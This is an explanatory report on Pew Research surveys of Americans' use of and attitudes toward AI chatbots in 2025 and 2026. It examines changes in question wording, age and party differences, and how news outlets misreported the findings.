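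In 2025, Pew added chatbots to a second long-running question, which asks where people turn first for breaking news. *Breaking News Paths* (2026), from the public relations professional society PRSA, lists the new answer options as AI chatbots, some other source, and not looking for more information. Preferred news organisations came first with 36%, ahead of search engines with 28% and social media with 19%. Only 1% chose chatbots. The margin of error for a share that small is about 0.4 points, so the group is tiny but real. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* instead compared the 1% with the poll's overall margin of 1.8 points, which applies to shares near 50%, and seemed to suggest that the figure might be zero.

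The new options slightly complicate the comparison with 2018, when 54% named a news organisation. At most about 12% of respondents in 2025 can have picked one of them. Even if all of those respondents would otherwise have chosen a news organisation, the share naming one would still have fallen by about six points.

The use of chatbots for news has grown since. In November 2026 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, citing Pew, reported in *Опрос* (2026) that about one in seven Americans get news this way. That figure almost certainly excludes people who do so rarely, because the total including them had already reached one in four a year earlier. If so, the comparable figure for 2025 is 9%. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, also found an increase, and reported that 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots see inaccurate information there at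 least sometimes, up from about half. That share could have risen without chatbots becoming less accurate, since people who use them more often have more chances to see a mistake.

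## What did his 2026 survey on AI find, and how reliable is it?

For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 members of the American Trends Panel between 17 and 23 February 2026, asking both how they use AI and what they expect from it. Use had grown a great deal, and far more people expected AI to harm society than to benefit it.

Pew invited 5,854 panel members, and 87% of them took part. The cumulative response rate was 3%:

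0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87 ≈ 0.03.

Only 12% of the people Pew approached answered a recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who joined were still active in February 2026. Most people who dropped out therefore did so before seeing a question about AI, so few can have left because of the topic. Pew weighted the sample by, among other things, how often people use the internet and how they voted in 2024, but it had no benchmark for interest in AI.

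The margin of sampling error was 1.6 points for the whole sample, 4.3 points for the 723 adults under 30, and 5.6 points for the 554 Asian adults, whose results represent only English speakers.

### Chatbot use and the changed questions

In the survey, 49% of adults said they use chatbots, and 24% use them daily. The most common purpose was searching for information (42% of all adults), and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. A fifth of adults used them for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. More adults (60%) said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% of adults read these summaries but don't use chatbots.

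Pew compared the 49% with 33% in August 2024, but it had changed both the wording of the question and who was asked. In 2024, it asked only people who had heard of chatbots, "Have you ever used" one, and counted the 28% who had heard nothing about them as non-users. In 2026, it asked everyone, "Do you ever use" one.

The new wording probably lowers the figure. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back would answer yes to the old question and probably no to the new one. Asking everyone could raise it, because a person may use Copilot at work without knowing the word "chatbot". But only 13% of adults in 2026 had heard nothing about chatbots. Even if all of them had said they used one, which is very unlikely, 36% of adults would be both aware of chatbots and using them, still more than the 33% in 2024. The rise is therefore real, and the share of people who have ever tried a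 chatbot may have grown by more than 16 points.

The longer series on ChatGPT has a similar break. Park and McClain (2026), in *Appendix*, a part of the same report, give the figures by age:

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (new question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| 65+ | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |
| All adults | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |

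Growth in ChatGPT use up to 2025 is easy to interpret because Pew asked the same question each time. According to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*, a fifth of adults had still heard nothing about ChatGPT in early 2025, and Pew counted them as non-users. In 2026, Pew showed everyone a list of ChatGPT and three other chatbots and asked which they ever use. A list can raise reported ChatGPT use by reminding people that they use it, but it can also lower it by keeping people from mistaking Gemini for ChatGPT.

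The changes make the 2026 column less reliable for comparing age groups. Use rose by only three points among adults under 30, which is within sampling error, but almost doubled among people aged 65 and over. ChatGPT may be running out of new young users, but both changes would narrow the age gap even if nobody's habits had changed. The new wording excludes lapsed users, and young adults had the most of these because more of them had tried ChatGPT. The old restriction to people who had heard of ChatGPT probably left out more of the oldest group.

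ChatGPT remained far ahead of Gemini (24%), Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%), Claude (6%) and Character.ai (3%). Pew asked only half the sample about each of these six, so their figures are less precise than ChatGPT's.

### Thirteen per cent for news

In August 2025, 25% of adults said they ever get news from chatbots. In February 2026, 13% said they use chatbots to get news, and Haner reports 35% for August 2026. If these figures formed a single series, the audience would have roughly halved in six months and then nearly tripled in the next six.

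The questions were different. In February, only people who had said they use chatbots saw the question about news, and they could answer only yes or no. In both August surveys, Pew asked how often people get news from chatbots and offered "rarely" as an answer. The 35% in August 2026 included 20% of adults who said rarely, 12% who said sometimes and 3% who said often. People who rarely get news this way might not think of news as something they use chatbots for, or might count it as searching for information, another item in the February list.

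The February figure is close to the share who get news from chatbots at least sometimes, which was 9% in August 2025 and 15% a year later. These more regular users probably answered yes to the yes-or-no question, while most of those who do so less often answered no.

### What people expect from AI

In the survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. Another 31% expected equal good and harm, and 13% were not sure. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives (31% negative, 23% positive). Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% thought it was advancing too slowly, and 71% thought it would make their personal information less secure.

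Pew asked these questions before the ones about chatbots, so a list of useful things that chatbots do could not have influenced the answers. It also reversed the order of the answer options for some respondents. But it did not tell people what to count as AI, so two people who both expected a negative effect may have been thinking of quite different kinds of AI. When Pew asked for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos.

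Two thirds of adults (67%) had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. The answers about government don't show how much regulation people want, because a respondent who expects weak rules and one who expects clumsy, excessive rules could both say they have no confidence.

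Young adults were the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect harm from AI.

| Age | Use chatbots | Positive for society | Negative for society | Not sure about society | Negative for them personally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% | 8% | 37% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 17% | 39% | 12% | 30% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 18% | 38% | 12% | 28% |
| 65+ | 23% | 15% | 35% | 21% | 28% |

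Part of the difference arises because older people were more often unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, about 52% of adults under 30 and 44% of those 65 and over expected AI to have a negative effect on society, a gap of about eight points instead of 13.

Something about being young other than chatbot use probably explains the pessimism of adults under 30 in the table, because other groups with high use were more optimistic. Upper-income adults used chatbots as much as adults under 30 did (66%), but 34% of them expected AI to be good for them personally and 24% expected it to be bad. Asian adults had the highest use of any racial or ethnic group (70%) and were twice as likely to expect a good personal effect as a bad one. Comparing the views of chatbot users and non-users would be a more direct test, but the report's appendix does not include that comparison.

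### The parties change places

In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%. (Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.) The five-point rise among all adults combines a nine-point fall among Republicans with a 20-point rise among Democrats.

The most likely reason is the change from a Democratic to a Republican president in January 2025, though Pew did not ask people why they answered as they did. A March 2025 survey found that 44% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, 2025), including 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats (Tech Brew, 2025). The 2026 question was worded differently, so only the direction is comparable. But Republicans were already the more trusting party two months after the inauguration, when the new administration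 had had little time to win or lose people's trust through its record on AI.

Which party controls the government explains less about people's views of companies. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in these views in 2024, but in 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. A separate poll by Axios and Harris found a similar split. In its report on that poll, The Washington Times (2026) noted that the shift coincided with an administration that favours AI development and deregulation. Democrats may now associate the companies with that policy, although neither poll establishes this.

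AI use has not become partisan in the same way. Half of Democrats and 49% of Republicans used chatbots, and the parties differed fairly little in how many expected AI to harm society (43% and 37%).

### Gottfried's statement and the press

When the report came out, Gottfried said of Americans, "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it," according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. This is a fair summary of the public as a whole, and the survey's totals show that at least some chatbot users are also sceptics. Since 49% of adults use chatbots and 71% expect AI to make their data less secure, at least 20% must do both. Among adults under 30, at least 14% both use chatbots and expect AI to harm society. The true figures are probably higher.

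Several news reports changed the meaning of the figures:

- Guskin and Schreier wrote that 49% had used chatbots "before", which is what Pew asked in 2024 but not in 2026.
- Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) put daily use at one in four users. It is one in four adults, or about half of users.
- TechSpot wrote that "most Americans" predict AI will be bad rather than good for society, but the figure is 40%.
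- The Next Web reported that 42% of chatbot users search for information with them. That is the share of all adults, and among users it is 86%.

The Next Web also wrote that 60% of non-users attributed their choice to a lack of interest "rather than lack of access or technical ability". But Pew asked respondents to rate each of five reasons, not to choose between them. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, privacy for 54%, and not knowing how to use chatbots for 29%.

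Other claims went beyond what the survey found. TechSpot wrote that concern about the speed of AI had picked up since Anthropic called its Mythos model too dangerous to release. Pew's topline has only one result on this question, from February 2026, so it can't show whether concern rose or why. The Next Web concluded that the gap between use and trust was widening. The gap did widen for trust in the government, but distrust of companies had not changed.

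### No question about losing control of AI

The report's topline contains no question about whether people could lose control of AI or whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest is the question about society, to which 20% of adults answered "very negative". Some of them may fear a disaster and others mass unemployment or widespread fake videos, but the survey can't distinguish between them. The 8% who first thought of robots and science fiction aren't a measure of fear either, since a person can think of *The Terminator* without expecting it to come true.

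Pew may have asked more questions than it published. In the topline, Pew describes the questions as part of a larger survey and marks a place where it has held some back. Pew later released questions on driverless vehicles from the same fieldwork, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

### Newer surveys

Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Pew has asked this question since 2021, so the answers show changes in mood better than the February questions about society and speed, which have no earlier results for comparison.

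*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9% were more excited than concerned. Concern was at 50% a year earlier, so the latest change could be due to chance. Concern rose much more between 2022 and 2023, from 38% to 52%.

The overall total held steady, but concern changed considerably within age groups. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, the first majority in that group. The pessimism of young adults in the February survey was therefore not a quirk of one sample.

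Fear of losing work is one possible cause. In June, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among all adults, the share rose from 64% to 71%. But people aged 30 to 49 were about as likely to expect job losses (74%), and in February they had been clearly less negative about AI's effect on society. Young people may feel more exposed because they are just starting their careers, or they may have other worries as well.

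*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of the same June sample were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Young adults had again become more pessimistic, this time about whether AI would improve patients' health.

These interviews took place shortly after the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign access to two of its models (Boing Boing, *Americans increasingly hate AI, but love chatting with it*). They were too early to reflect the AI controversies of the following months. Pew's later releases include Haner's figures on news and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which found that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information. Both measure how people use chatbots,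 so they can't show whether the public became more worried about AI during the autumn.
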